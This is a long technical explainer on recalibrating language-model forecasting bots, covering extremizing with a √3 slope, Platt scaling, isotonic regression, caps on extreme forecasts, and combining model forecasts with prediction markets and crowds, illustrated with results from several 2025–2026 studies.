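Let f be how often events of a certain kind happen. Changing the forecast for them from p to q changes the average Brier score by

(q − f)² − (p − f)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2f)

Raising a forecast from p to q improves the average Brier score only if f, the fraction of such events that happen, is above the midpoint (p + q)/2. Moving from 70.9% to 82.4%, for example, lowers the score by 0.054 if the event happens and raises it by 0.176 if it doesn't, so the move helps only if such events happen more than 76.6% of the time. Lowering a forecast helps only if f is below the midpoint.

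The table shows the effect of a slope of √3, with the break-even frequency under each score.

| Forecast | After the slope | Break-even, Brier score | Break-even, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| 60% | 66.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 70.9% | 82.4% | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| 97% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |

The slope moves forecasts between 70% and 80% the most, by about 12 points, and barely changes those near 50%. Near 100%, the change is also small in percentage points, but it improves the score only if misses are very rare. At 97%, they must be rarer than about one in 60 under the Brier score and one in 90 under the log score.

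A single slope also can't correct every degree of hedging. In the Bridgewater team's example, a model gives a probability of 60% when the true probability is 85%. Correcting that forecast takes a slope of 4.3, which would also turn an 80% forecast into 99.7%.

### Where does the square root of 3 come from?

The number comes from a theorem about combining experts' estimates of a quantity such as economic growth. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, imagine an aggregator who knows the prior, meaning the best estimate before anyone consults an expert, and then hears from k experts. The aggregator moves the average estimate away from the prior by a factor d:

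new estimate = prior + d × (average − prior)

In one example, US growth has historically averaged 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average of their predictions is 1.33%. The recommended extremizing factor for three experts is 1.42, which moves the estimate further from the historical average, to 0.64%.

The right factor depends on how much the experts' information overlaps, and the aggregator doesn't know that. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore looked for a factor that does reasonably well in the worst case. They measured a rule by how much it reduces squared error compared with the prior alone, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. Their formula for the factor is

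d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1)

This gives 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, approaching √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows. With five experts, the rule guarantees 41% of the possible improvement, compared with 34% for a plain average.

The guarantee requires a condition called *projective substitutes*, a strong form of diminishing returns to information. It rules out cases where pieces of information are useless separately but decisive together. For example, suppose two experts each see one of two fair coin flips, and the question is whether the flips match. Each expert can only forecast 50%. Together they know the answer, but no rule can recover it from two 50% forecasts.

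Formulas in the same paper show how much accuracy the compromise loses with five experts in two extreme cases. In one, each expert knows one of five independent pieces of information that add up to the quantity. In the other, all five experts have the same information.

| Factor | Share of possible improvement, independent information | Share of possible improvement, identical information |
|---|---|---|
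| 1 (plain average) | 36% | 100% |
| 1.53 | 52% | 72% |
| 1.73 | 57% | 46% |

Repeated runs of one model are much closer to the second case. If five runs have identical information and report it accurately, extremizing by a factor of √3 loses more than half of the information in their forecasts. The theorem still holds for such runs because it allows for complete overlap, but the factor is meant to guard against unknown overlap. A developer who knows that the runs share nearly all their evidence should use a factor close to 1.

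The theorem doesn't justify multiplying log odds by √3 either, because its proof doesn't carry over to an average of log odds. It does cover probabilities, since an event can be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule it supports multiplies the distance between the average probability and the prior. With a prior of 50% and five forecasts averaging 70%, the result is 50 + 1.53 × 20, or about 81%. Neyman and Roughgarden note that other researchers have studied methods specifically for extremizing probabilities, and say this is not their setting.

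*AIA Forecaster* nevertheless takes √3 from this theorem and uses it as a slope on log odds, because the team wanted a number from outside its own data that couldn't be overfitted to its benchmarks. That is a sensible precaution, but √3 is the limit for infinitely many experts, and the formula gives 1.62 for the bot's ten runs. Justifying the larger slope requires evidence that the model hedges. The theorem doesn't cover hedging because it assumes that every expert reports an honest best estimate.

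### Extremizing away from what?

Neyman and Roughgarden also proved that an aggregator who doesn't know the prior can't do much better than a plain average. Extremizing away from 50% amounts to assuming that the prior is 50%, which is badly wrong for many questions.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* for using the base rate as the reference point instead of 50%. They give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

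On the log-odds scale, extremizing away from a base rate r means

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(r/(1 − r)) + b × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(r/(1 − r))]

The table applies a slope of √3 to forecasts of rain in Phoenix.

| Forecast | Extremized away from 50% | Extremized away from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 18.7% | 53.5% |
| 60% | 66.9% | 91.0% |

Extremizing moves the 30% forecast in opposite directions depending on which of the two reference points is used. The rise to 53.5% is right only if the forecasters have different enough evidence from one another to justify a slope that large.

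The same problem arises in one of the Lichtendahl paper's data sets, a set of about a million US home loans, 8.5% of which defaulted. A loan with a 20% forecast is more than twice as risky as average, but extremizing away from 50% with a slope of √3 would lower that forecast to 8.3%, slightly below average.

Extremizing away from a base rate r is Platt scaling with slope b and intercept (1 − b) × ln(r/(1 − r)). Fitting both a slope and an intercept therefore also estimates a reference point from the data, unless the slope is exactly 1. Scaling with only a slope fixes the reference point at 50%.

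A single reference point may still not suit every question. Coups are rare, for example, while a stock index has a close to even chance of rising. Murphy's bot can use separate intercepts for different question sources. Separate values are harder to estimate for categories with few past outcomes, so *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which recalibrates forecasts from outside sources, blends the slope and intercept for each category with those for all questions together. A category's own values get a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of past outcomes, so the weight is 17% with 10 outcomes and 80% with 200.

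*Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) uses a simpler correction for Jev, a model that makes weekly forecasts about the Nasdaq-100 stock index. It shifts the average log odds of Jev's forecasts to match the event's long-run frequency and leaves the slope at 1. That frequency comes mostly from 35 years of index history, so the correction can start after only four forecasts. The correction suits questions with a long and fairly stable history, but most political questions have no comparable record.

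Peker and Wilkening try to find the reference point when there is no history. For example, the members of a group might all start at 70% because of something they all read, and then see private evidence against the event that lowers their average to 60%. Extremizing away from 50% raises this average to 67%, despite the new evidence against the event, whereas extremizing away from 70% lowers it to 52%.

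One method estimates the shared starting point, or prior, by asking each person for a forecast and for a guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts. People with strong private evidence expect the others' forecasts to be less extreme than their own, while someone with no private evidence expects the others' average to equal their own forecast. The shared prior is therefore the level at which the two answers coincide. The method generally improved calibration on questions about general knowledge, sports and art prices. It would probably work poorly with repeated runs of one model, because runs with almost no private evidence would give nearly the same answer to both questions at every level, leaving no clear point at which to locate the prior.

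### When should forecasts move inward?

Sometimes the right way to combine forecasts is to move their average toward the base rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this *antiextremizing* and show that it can be correct even when every forecaster is calibrated.

In one of their examples, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default. The experts start with no idea of the default rate and estimate it from past loans using a standard rule, dividing the number of defaults plus 1 by the number of loans plus 2. Each expert has seen two loans. The first saw two defaults and forecasts 75%. The second saw one default and forecasts 50%. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%.

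If the experts saw four different loans, three of them defaulted, and the right combined forecast is 4/6, or 66.7%, which is further from the 50% starting point than the average. But if both experts saw one of the loans, that loan must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. In that case there were only three loans and two defaults, and the right forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The average is too high here because it counts the shared default twice.

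Extremizing can still be right when experts share evidence. If both experts had said 3/4, the right answer would be 80% with one shared loan and 83% with none, so both cases call for extremizing. The published version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, treats forecasts on both sides of the base rate as a sign that antiextremizing may be right.

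Forecasts should also move inward when the forecaster is overconfident, which takes a slope below 1. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) gives an extreme case. It asked models whether cancer drug trials would be completed, and about 75% were. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored worse than it would have by forecasting the base rate every time. Platt scaling reduced its Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148, whereas extremizing could only have made such forecasts worse.

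If a model often gives forecasts of 0 or 100%, the cap on those forecasts can matter a lot. Suppose events that the model calls certain actually happen 85% of the time. With a cap at 98%, a slope of 0.45 corrects those forecasts, but it also lowers a 90% forecast to 73%. With a cap at 99.9999%, the required slope is only 0.13, which lowers a 90% forecast to 57%. Such a model may therefore need a separate rule for forecasts of 0 and 100%.

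### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling can only bend the calibration curve in one way, so its formula is a poor fit for a model that is calibrated below 70% but overconfident above it, as GPT-4.1 was in an earlier test. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It finds the correction that best fits past outcomes, requiring only that a higher original forecast never gets a lower corrected one.

The usual procedure sorts past forecasts from lowest to highest and looks at what happened. Wherever a lower forecast has a higher frequency of Yes than the next one up, it merges the two and gives both their average frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall. Here is a small example:

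| Past forecast | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrected forecast | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The 30% event happened and the 40% event didn't, so the procedure merges the two forecasts, and it does the same at 60% and 70%. Forecasts from 30% to 70% all become 50%, losing any difference between them. At the ends, the method assigns 0% or 100% on the basis of one event each. Both problems shrink with more data, but a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% can still ruin a log score. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* limits isotonic results to between 1% and 99% for this or a similar reason.

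Isotonic regression's extra flexibility over Platt scaling seems to matter little in practice. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.129 with either method. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, isotonic regression scored 0.0756 and Platt scaling 0.0757 on 4,974 questions. On the 498 ForecastBench questions in *AIA Forecaster*, isotonic regression did slightly worse than Platt scaling. For a bot with a few hundred resolved questions, it is safer to estimate Platt scaling's two parameters than a whole curve.

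### Fitting on past outcomes, and the problem of hindsight

Platt scaling is fitted with an ordinary logistic regression of outcomes on the log odds of past forecasts. This gives the slope and intercept that would have produced the best total log score on those forecasts. The fit should use only outcomes already known on the forecast date, because the results are useful only if the same correction could have been made then.

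*Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of prediction markets about personal goals, does this with a single split. It fits corrections on 11,435 markets that opened and resolved before January 1, 2025, and tests them on markets that opened later. The Nasdaq study updates its correction as outcomes arrive, and applies Platt scaling to Jev only after 26 outcomes have arrived.

Fitting in time order can also bias the correction, because some questions can resolve Yes early but can't resolve No until their deadline. Consider 100 questions about whether something will happen by December 31, of which 30 will eventually resolve Yes. By June, perhaps 15 have resolved, all of them Yes. A correction fitted to those 15 would push all later forecasts upward. Using only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this.

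A more basic objection is that fitting a correction nearly always improves past scores, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and any apparent miscalibration was due to chance. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave the forecasts unchanged, so the best-fitting pair can't score worse than no correction on the data used to choose it. Finding a slope that would have improved past scores is therefore no evidence that extremizing will improve future ones.

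By standard statistical approximations, fitting an unneeded slope and intercept to 100 past questions improves the average log score on those questions by about 0.01 and worsens it on new questions by about the same amount. The fitted slope is also imprecise. If a calibrated bot has made 100 forecasts, all at 20% or 80%, chance could easily produce a fitted slope anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.35. With 26 forecasts, the range is about 0.3 to 1.7.

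Fitting can still be worthwhile, because a large enough true fault will stand out from this noise. But the objection is a reason to judge a correction only on later questions, or to fix the slope beforehand. The Bridgewater team fixed its slope at √3, a value that didn't come from its ForecastBench questions, where 2.27 would have scored best. But it chose Platt scaling after comparing it with log-odds extremizing, isotonic regression and a linear correction on those same questions, so the choice of method still benefited from hindsight.

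## Does recalibration make forecasts more accurate?

In most published tests on language models, recalibration lowered the Brier score by 0.005 to 0.02, often more than averaging several runs does. The gain shrinks or disappears when the model is already calibrated, and a correction learned from one set of questions can make forecasts worse on another.

### Bridgewater's comparison of corrections

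Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* tested several corrections on the 498 ForecastBench questions. Some used a fixed slope of √3. It fitted the others either on the same benchmark, leaving out the question being corrected, or on the older questions that Halawi and colleagues published with their bot.

| Correction | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
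| Platt scaling of the mean | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized log-odds pool | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The uncorrected mean scored 0.1140, so the fixed slope lowered the score by 0.0064, or 5.6%. That is about 1.5 times the bot's gain from averaging ten runs, and it requires no extra runs. If the 498 questions were independent, chance alone would typically move the difference by roughly 0.003. The gain is about twice that, which is decent evidence that the correction helps, though the evidence is weaker because some of the questions are related.

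Several of the differences between methods are too small to mean much, such as the 0.0005 between the fixed slope and the one fitted on the same benchmark. The results from fitting on other data are more informative. Platt scaling kept about half of its gain when the team fitted it on Halawi and colleagues' questions. Isotonic regression kept only about a seventh, probably because a more flexible curve fits more of the quirks of a particular set of questions. The choice of data may also have hurt both methods, because many of the older questions resolved before o3's reported knowledge cutoff of May 2024, so some of the answers may have been in its training data.

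Forecasts between 60% and 80% gained the most from rescaling, followed by those between 20% and 40%. In the paper's example, a forecast falls from 49.7% to 38.1%, but a slope of √3 would lower it only to 49.5%.

The full bot also scored 0.1076 after rescaling, although its supervising model had already improved the score to 0.1125. The supervisor's benefit may disappear after rescaling, or the table's figure may be for the full bot, in which case rescaling improved the score by only 0.0049. Either way, rescaling improved the score more than the supervisor did.

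### Correcting both sides of a comparison

On the same questions, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110. Bridgewater's bot scored worse than this before rescaling, with or without its supervisor, and better afterwards. Its lead therefore depended on rescaling, which was not applied to the superforecasters' forecasts.

The team checked this by rescaling the superforecasters' forecasts too. The superforecasters scored best with a slope of 1.72, almost exactly √3. The bot with its fixed slope still beat them. But the bot's lead over their uncorrected forecasts, 0.0034, could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15), and correcting those forecasts makes the lead smaller. The team says only that the two are statistically indistinguishable.

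Both sides need the same correction because rescaling adds no knowledge about any particular event. It uses a general pattern, such as that events forecast at 70% tend to happen 80% of the time, which anyone can use to adjust any forecaster's probabilities. If only the bot gets the correction, its lead may not reflect better research or reasoning. The choice of pooling rule can distort a comparison in the same way. In the benchmark's survey of the general public, the median forecast scored 0.1451 and the mean scored 0.1586, so a bot would look much better against the mean.

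Nobody trained the superforecasters to hedge, yet their forecasts needed nearly as large a slope as the bot's. This also casts some doubt on the idea that the bot needs extremizing because its training taught it to hedge. One possible reason for the superforecasters' slope is that their median combined about eight people with different information. Another is that the questions had fewer surprises than usual, which would make every sensible forecaster look underconfident. In that case, the best slope on the next set of questions would be lower for both humans and bots.

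A 2024 paper by Phan and colleagues, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, shows what can happen when only one side gets a correction. Metaculus (2026) gives the scores on its 177 past Metaculus questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Bot, uncorrected | 0.0999 |
| Human crowd, uncorrected | 0.0952 |
| Bot after Platt scaling | 0.0934 |

The bot beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts. Platt scaling improved the bot's score by 0.0065. If it had improved the crowd's score by a third as much, the crowd would have stayed ahead. The bot's lead of 0.0018 was also small for 177 questions. If the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, chance alone would move the difference in scores by about 0.005.

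The result did not hold on new questions. Danny Halawi, who had led the work on the earlier bot, ran Phan and colleagues' code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. According to *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that quotes his findings, the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The bot's deficit was eight times as large as the gain from Platt scaling in the original test, so choosing a better slope could not plausibly have closed the gap.

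Critics suspected that later information had reached the bot in the original backtest. They pointed to confusion over the model's knowledge cutoff and to unreliable dates on Google search results. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, an essay from FutureSearch, argues that Phan and colleagues' paper and similar ones misled the public. A Twitter thread about their result had more than 500,000 views.

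Leaked information can also distort a correction. A bot with some access to the answers will be right more often than its stated probabilities imply, so a slope fitted to its forecasts will be too steep. Applying that slope to live questions, where nothing leaks, will make the forecasts overconfident.

### Metaculus's bots, Kimi and Gemini

Metaculus found a larger gain when it applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The Brier score improved by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant. The first of these tournaments had 34 bot makers and 424 questions. Some of the bots had already averaged several runs. In the second quarter, most of the 42 bots that Metaculus ran itself made five forecasts per question and submitted a combination.

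Metaculus does not say in its summary whether it fitted and scored the correction on the same questions. If it did, probably a small part of the gain comes from overfitting. Fitting a slope and an intercept to 200 questions would improve a Brier score of 0.20 by only about 0.002 through chance. The p-values are harder to trust, because bots that answer the same questions tend to do well or badly on the same ones. If the test treated the bots as independent, the p-values are too small.

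The summary also doesn't report the fitted slopes, so the result supports learning a correction from a bot's record but doesn't show that these bots' forecasts needed extremizing.

Murphy found that the benefit of recalibration depended on the model. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index on ForecastBench questions by 1.48 points. The gain was only 0.72 points when the bot also had the crowd's forecast, which was already a good guide to the probability. A version with a separate intercept for each source of questions gained 1.80 points without the crowd's forecast and 0.98 points with it. For a bot with an index of 70, a gain of 1.48 points lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.081.

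Murphy found no statistically clear gain overall with Gemini 3.1 Pro. He had only 400 questions, so he could have missed a small gain, but a developer who switched from Kimi to Gemini could not have counted on the correction to keep helping.

Some of Kimi's gain may have come from compensating for unfinished runs. In other early experiments, Kimi failed to submit a final forecast for about 18% of market questions, even with the bot's written record of its evidence, so the bot used an intermediate estimate. Every run starts at 50%, so intermediate estimates are likely to be too close to 50%, and a steeper slope would partly correct that. Fixing the failed runs would be better, because a slope also changes the forecasts from runs that finished normally.

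### Can training on outcomes replace correction?

Developers can train a model to make better forecasts instead of correcting its forecasts afterwards. They have it forecast many events whose outcomes are known and use reinforcement learning to reward accurate probabilities. If the reward is a proper score, the model should learn to state calibrated probabilities.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* includes two models trained this way. Turtel and colleagues made Future-as-a-label-32B from the open model Qwen3-32B, using 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles and a reward based on the log score. OpenForecaster-8B, made from the smaller Qwen3-8B, was trained on about 52,000 open-ended questions as well as yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with rewards for both correct answers and good Brier scores.

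The study compares these two with four ordinary models on 1,614 Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The team fitted the corrections on 1,917 questions that had resolved in the preceding months. Its version of Platt scaling works on the probability itself instead of the log odds. The table gives Brier scores.

| Model | Uncorrected | Average of several runs | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
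|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.137 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | – | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.151 | 0.141 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | – | 0.141 | 0.139 |

The four ordinary models were overconfident, and recalibrating a single forecast from any of them helped more than averaging several. Platt scaling improved Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts by 0.017, compared with 0.003 from averaging three runs. Extremizing these models' forecasts would have made them more overconfident.

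Platt scaling helped only one of the two trained models. It lowered OpenForecaster-8B's score by 0.016, but it did not improve Future-as-a-label-32B's score and slightly worsened that model's calibration. One possible reason is that OpenForecaster was trained mostly on open-ended questions, so it had less training in giving probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The models also differ in size and reward, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. As with any other model, a developer should check a trained model's record before recalibrating its forecasts.

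A correction could achieve most of what training did. Qwen3-32B with isotonic regression scored 0.137, the same as the trained model made from it, and Qwen3-8B scored better with either correction than OpenForecaster did without one. But training also improved discrimination slightly, which rescaling can't do. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, Qwen3-32B gave the higher probability to the one that happened 66.1% of the time, and its trained version did so 67.7% of the time. For the smaller pair, the figures were 63.3% and 66.3%. Rescaling, however, needs only past forecasts and their outcomes, and it works on commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

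The team then applied the corrections fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Platt scaling worsened Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251 and its calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148. Qwen3-8B's Brier score stayed at 0.258, but its calibration error rose. The gains from training didn't reliably carry over to Kalshi either. Future-as-a-label-32B scored 0.258, worse than the untrained Qwen3-32B, while OpenForecaster-8B did better than the model it was trained from.

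A likely explanation is that the share of questions that resolved Yes differed between the two sets. On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, the corrected models were on the right side of 50% more than 80% of the time, even though most of them were poor at ranking events. This suggests that one answer, probably No, was much more common. A correction fitted to such questions lowers most forecasts. On Kalshi, the same models were right only about 60% of the time, so the answers were probably more evenly split, and lowering the forecasts made them less accurate.

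The study's own method is meant to solve this problem with a small language model, of about a billion parameters, that takes the question and another model's forecast and produces a corrected probability. Because the question is part of its input, the small model can correct the same forecast differently for different kinds of question. The team trained it on outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts for each question. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling, and on Kalshi it improved Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.228.

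When given no forecast to correct, the small model still scored 0.140 on the main test, almost the same as Llama 3.3 70B after Platt scaling. Evidently, much of what it had learned was which kinds of question tend to resolve Yes. Its gains therefore come partly from combining its own forecast with the one it is given, as well as from recalibration.

### Caps on extreme forecasts

A cap is a simpler correction. The developer chooses limits, such as 2% and 98%, and moves any forecast outside them to the nearer limit. This requires no past data and leaves all other forecasts unchanged.

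Caps are most useful under a log score because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The table shows the effect of capping a bot's 99.9% forecast. The second and third columns are in points on Metaculus's baseline scale. The last two columns show how often such forecasts must be wrong for the cap to improve the average score.

| Cap | Lost if the event happens | Saved if it doesn't | Break-even, log score | Break-even, Brier score |
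|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.3 | 332 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 180 |
| 98% | 2.8 | 432 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 95 |
| 95% | 7.3 | 564 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 40 |

A 98% cap lowers the bot's score by less than 3 points each time it is right, and raises it by more than the points from four perfect forecasts each time it is wrong. The same cap would improve the Brier score on a miss by only 0.038. Caps still lower the score of a bot whose high confidence is justified. If it forecasts 99.9% a hundred times and is right every time, a 95% cap lowers its total score by 726 points.

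Many of a bot's worst errors come from wrong or outdated information rather than from how it weighs evidence. Developers told Metaculus about bots that mistook an open question for a resolved one and submitted a near-certain forecast. Other bots relied on old news or invented a fact. Such errors may be too rare to appear in a record of a few hundred questions, so a correction fitted to that record may not protect against them. A cap on how extreme a forecast can be limits the damage from even the first such error.

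The evidence that caps help in practice is weaker than it first looked. The correlation of 0.48 between capping and success in fall 2025 comes from only 29 prize winners among the 39 developers who answered Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*. Metaculus' percentages imply that seven of the top 15 winners used caps, compared with four of the other 14. If two of those seven had not used caps, the two groups would have used them at almost the same rate.

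The pattern did not recur in spring 2026. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found a correlation of −0.03 between capping and score among 41 bots. With so few bots, the true correlation could plausibly range from about −0.3 to 0.3. The two surveys also aren't fully comparable, since the fall figure covers only prize winners. Bots may have been making fewer confident mistakes by spring, in which case capping would have helped less.

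Bots that extremized tended to do worse in spring, with a correlation of −0.30. The p-value was 0.055, but Metaculus tested 33 features, and the result was far from significant after adjustment for multiple testing. Developers' accounts in Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* are mixed. Two dropped extremizing because it seemed to do harm, while another reported that calibrating forecasts after the model's response had worked. A fourth placed 20th in the fall with a simple bot and fell to about 63rd after the bot began extremizing, blending in the crowd's forecasts and declining to forecast when research was thin, but it is unclear which of these changes caused the drop.

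Extremizing could well improve Bridgewater's results and still hurt bots in these tournaments, because Bridgewater used the Brier score and Metaculus uses a log score. Suppose a bot gives 70% on 100 questions, of which 80 resolve Yes, and 97% on another 100, of which 96 resolve Yes. The bot is too cautious on the first group and slightly overconfident on the second.

| Correction | Brier score | Log score |
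|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | −0.348 |
| Cap at 95% | 0.104 | −0.348 |
| Slope of √3 | 0.100 | −0.372 |
| Slope of √3, then a cap at 95% | 0.099 | −0.335 |

The slope raises the 70% forecasts to 81%, close to the true frequency, which improves both scores. But it also raises the 97% forecasts to 99.8%, and four misses at that level make the overall log score worse than before. The cap lowers those forecasts to 95% and doesn't change the ones at 81%. In this example, the cap has almost no effect by itself, but it allows the bot to benefit from extremizing under either score.

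Applying a slope of √3 and then a 95% cap turns every original forecast above about 85% into 95%, so the bot no longer distinguishes likely events from nearly certain ones. With a 98% cap, this happens only above about 90%. The cap has to come last, because applying the slope to a forecast already capped at 98% can raise it to 99.9%.

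## Does a model's forecast improve on a crowd or market?

Many questions already have a public forecast, such as a prediction market's price or the median forecast of a human crowd. A language model's forecast can be used to replace the public one or to adjust it. Replacing it makes sense only if the model is more accurate, but adjusting it can make sense even if the model is clearly less accurate, because the two forecasts may have different errors.

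When used instead of a market, the best current models seem to forecast roughly as well as one. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) backtested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 54 questions that also had a price on Polymarket, where people bet real money. The models forecast as of July 1, 2026, and could search news and web pages from before that date, but not prediction-market sites. With search, six of the eight scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index. Without search, all eight scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With 54 questions, chance could easily move a model's score by two or three points relative to the market's, so the test doesn't show that any model beats the market.

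### When a less accurate forecast helps

*When Do Language Models Add Value?*, by Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, includes a derivation of how far to move an external forecast toward a model's. Let g be the external forecast, f the model's forecast and o the outcome. Moving a fraction λ of the way from g to f gives the combined forecast

g + λ(f − g)

Write d = f − g for the model's disagreement and e = g − o for the external forecast's error. The combined forecast's error is e + λd, so its Brier score is

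(mean of e²) + 2λM + λ²A

where M is the mean of d × e and A is the mean of d². The first term is the external forecast's own score. The whole expression is lowest when

λ = −M/A

and the combined score is then lower than the external forecast's by M²/A.

The sign of M determines whether the model should get any weight. If the model tends to be lower than the market when the market is too high, and higher when the market is too low, M is negative and the combined forecast should move toward the model. If the model's differences from the market are unrelated to the market's errors, M is zero and the model should get no weight, however large those differences are. If M is positive, the combined forecast should move away from the model.

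Suppose a market gives 60% to each of 100 questions, and a model splits them into two groups:

| | Market | Model | Share that happened | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions | 60% | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| 50 questions | 60% | 20% | 50% | 48% |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.280 | – | 0.231 |

This model is worse than a constant forecast of 50%, but it is high where the market is too low and low where the market is too high. M is −0.03 and A is 0.10, so the best λ is 0.3, and the combination beats the market by 0.009. If events in both groups had happened 60% of the time, the same disagreements would not have helped, and the best λ would have been zero.

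This λ is the weight from the earlier rule for two models, with the market replacing one of them. A model with a worse Brier score than the market should therefore still get some weight if the gap is less than A. In the example, the gap is 0.04 and A is 0.10.

### What four open models added

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji tested this on 4,974 yes-or-no questions with external forecasts. About 2,900 had a market price from Polymarket or the play-money site Manifold, and another 1,500 had a human crowd's forecast. The remaining 520 concerned data series such as US economic statistics, and for most of these the team averaged the forecasts of several standard statistical models. Four open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, forecast every question without search and without seeing the external forecast.

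The team's combination rule gives the external forecast and each model a weight, and the weights sum to one and can be negative. Each source of questions has its own weights, which the rule blends with the overall weights when the source has few past outcomes. The rule then recalibrates the combined forecast with isotonic regression. The team fitted everything in time order and left the external forecast unchanged until 150 questions had resolved.

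| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Pool of the four models | 0.0873 |
| External forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Combination, same weights for every source | 0.0743 |
| Combination, separate weights for each source | 0.0732 |

The best model was 25% worse than the recalibrated external forecast, but the full combination was 3.35% better, a gain of 0.0025 (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0037). The team recalibrated the external forecast before the comparison, so rescaling alone can't explain the gain. The gain is small, at less than half a point on the Brier Index, and more than two fifths of it came from letting the weights differ between sources. Four methods with more flexibility, which could also vary the weights from question to question, showed no statistically detectable further improvement.

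The gain depended heavily on the source of the external forecast:

| External forecast | Questions | Brier improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0037 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| INFER, a crowd-forecasting site | 601 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
| Statistical models of US economic data | 214 | 0.0079 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |
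| Statistical models of stock prices | 95 | 0.0003 | −0.0002 to 0.0009 |

The models added almost nothing to Polymarket's prices but clearly improved on Manifold's, which suggests that real-money traders had already used most of the information in the models' forecasts. For stock prices, however, the external forecast scored 0.242, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and the models couldn't predict the movements either.

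The same pattern appeared within sources. The team ranked 4,454 market and crowd questions by number of participants or trading volume and split them into four equal groups.

| Participation | Average total weight on the models | Brier improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| Second quarter | 0.15 | 0.0013 |
| Third quarter | 0.08 | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

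The improvements in this table come from a simpler test that fitted one weight per group on the earlier 80% of questions and scored it on the rest. In the busiest quarter, the improvement could easily be zero. The link between participation and improvement held after the team allowed for the source, the time until resolution and how extreme the external forecast was. This may be because a larger crowd has already found most of the public information, but popular questions also differ from obscure ones in other ways, and a larger crowd isn't necessarily more accurate.

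These 4,974 questions were the team's development set, so the gain needs a separate test on later questions. On 1,173 questions from February 26, 2026 onward, the combination beat the recalibrated external forecast by 0.0023, with an interval of −0.0004 to 0.0049. The estimate is close to the original one, but the interval includes zero. By a rough calculation, a test would need about 3,300 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming a gain of that size.

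### Adding a searching bot to a market

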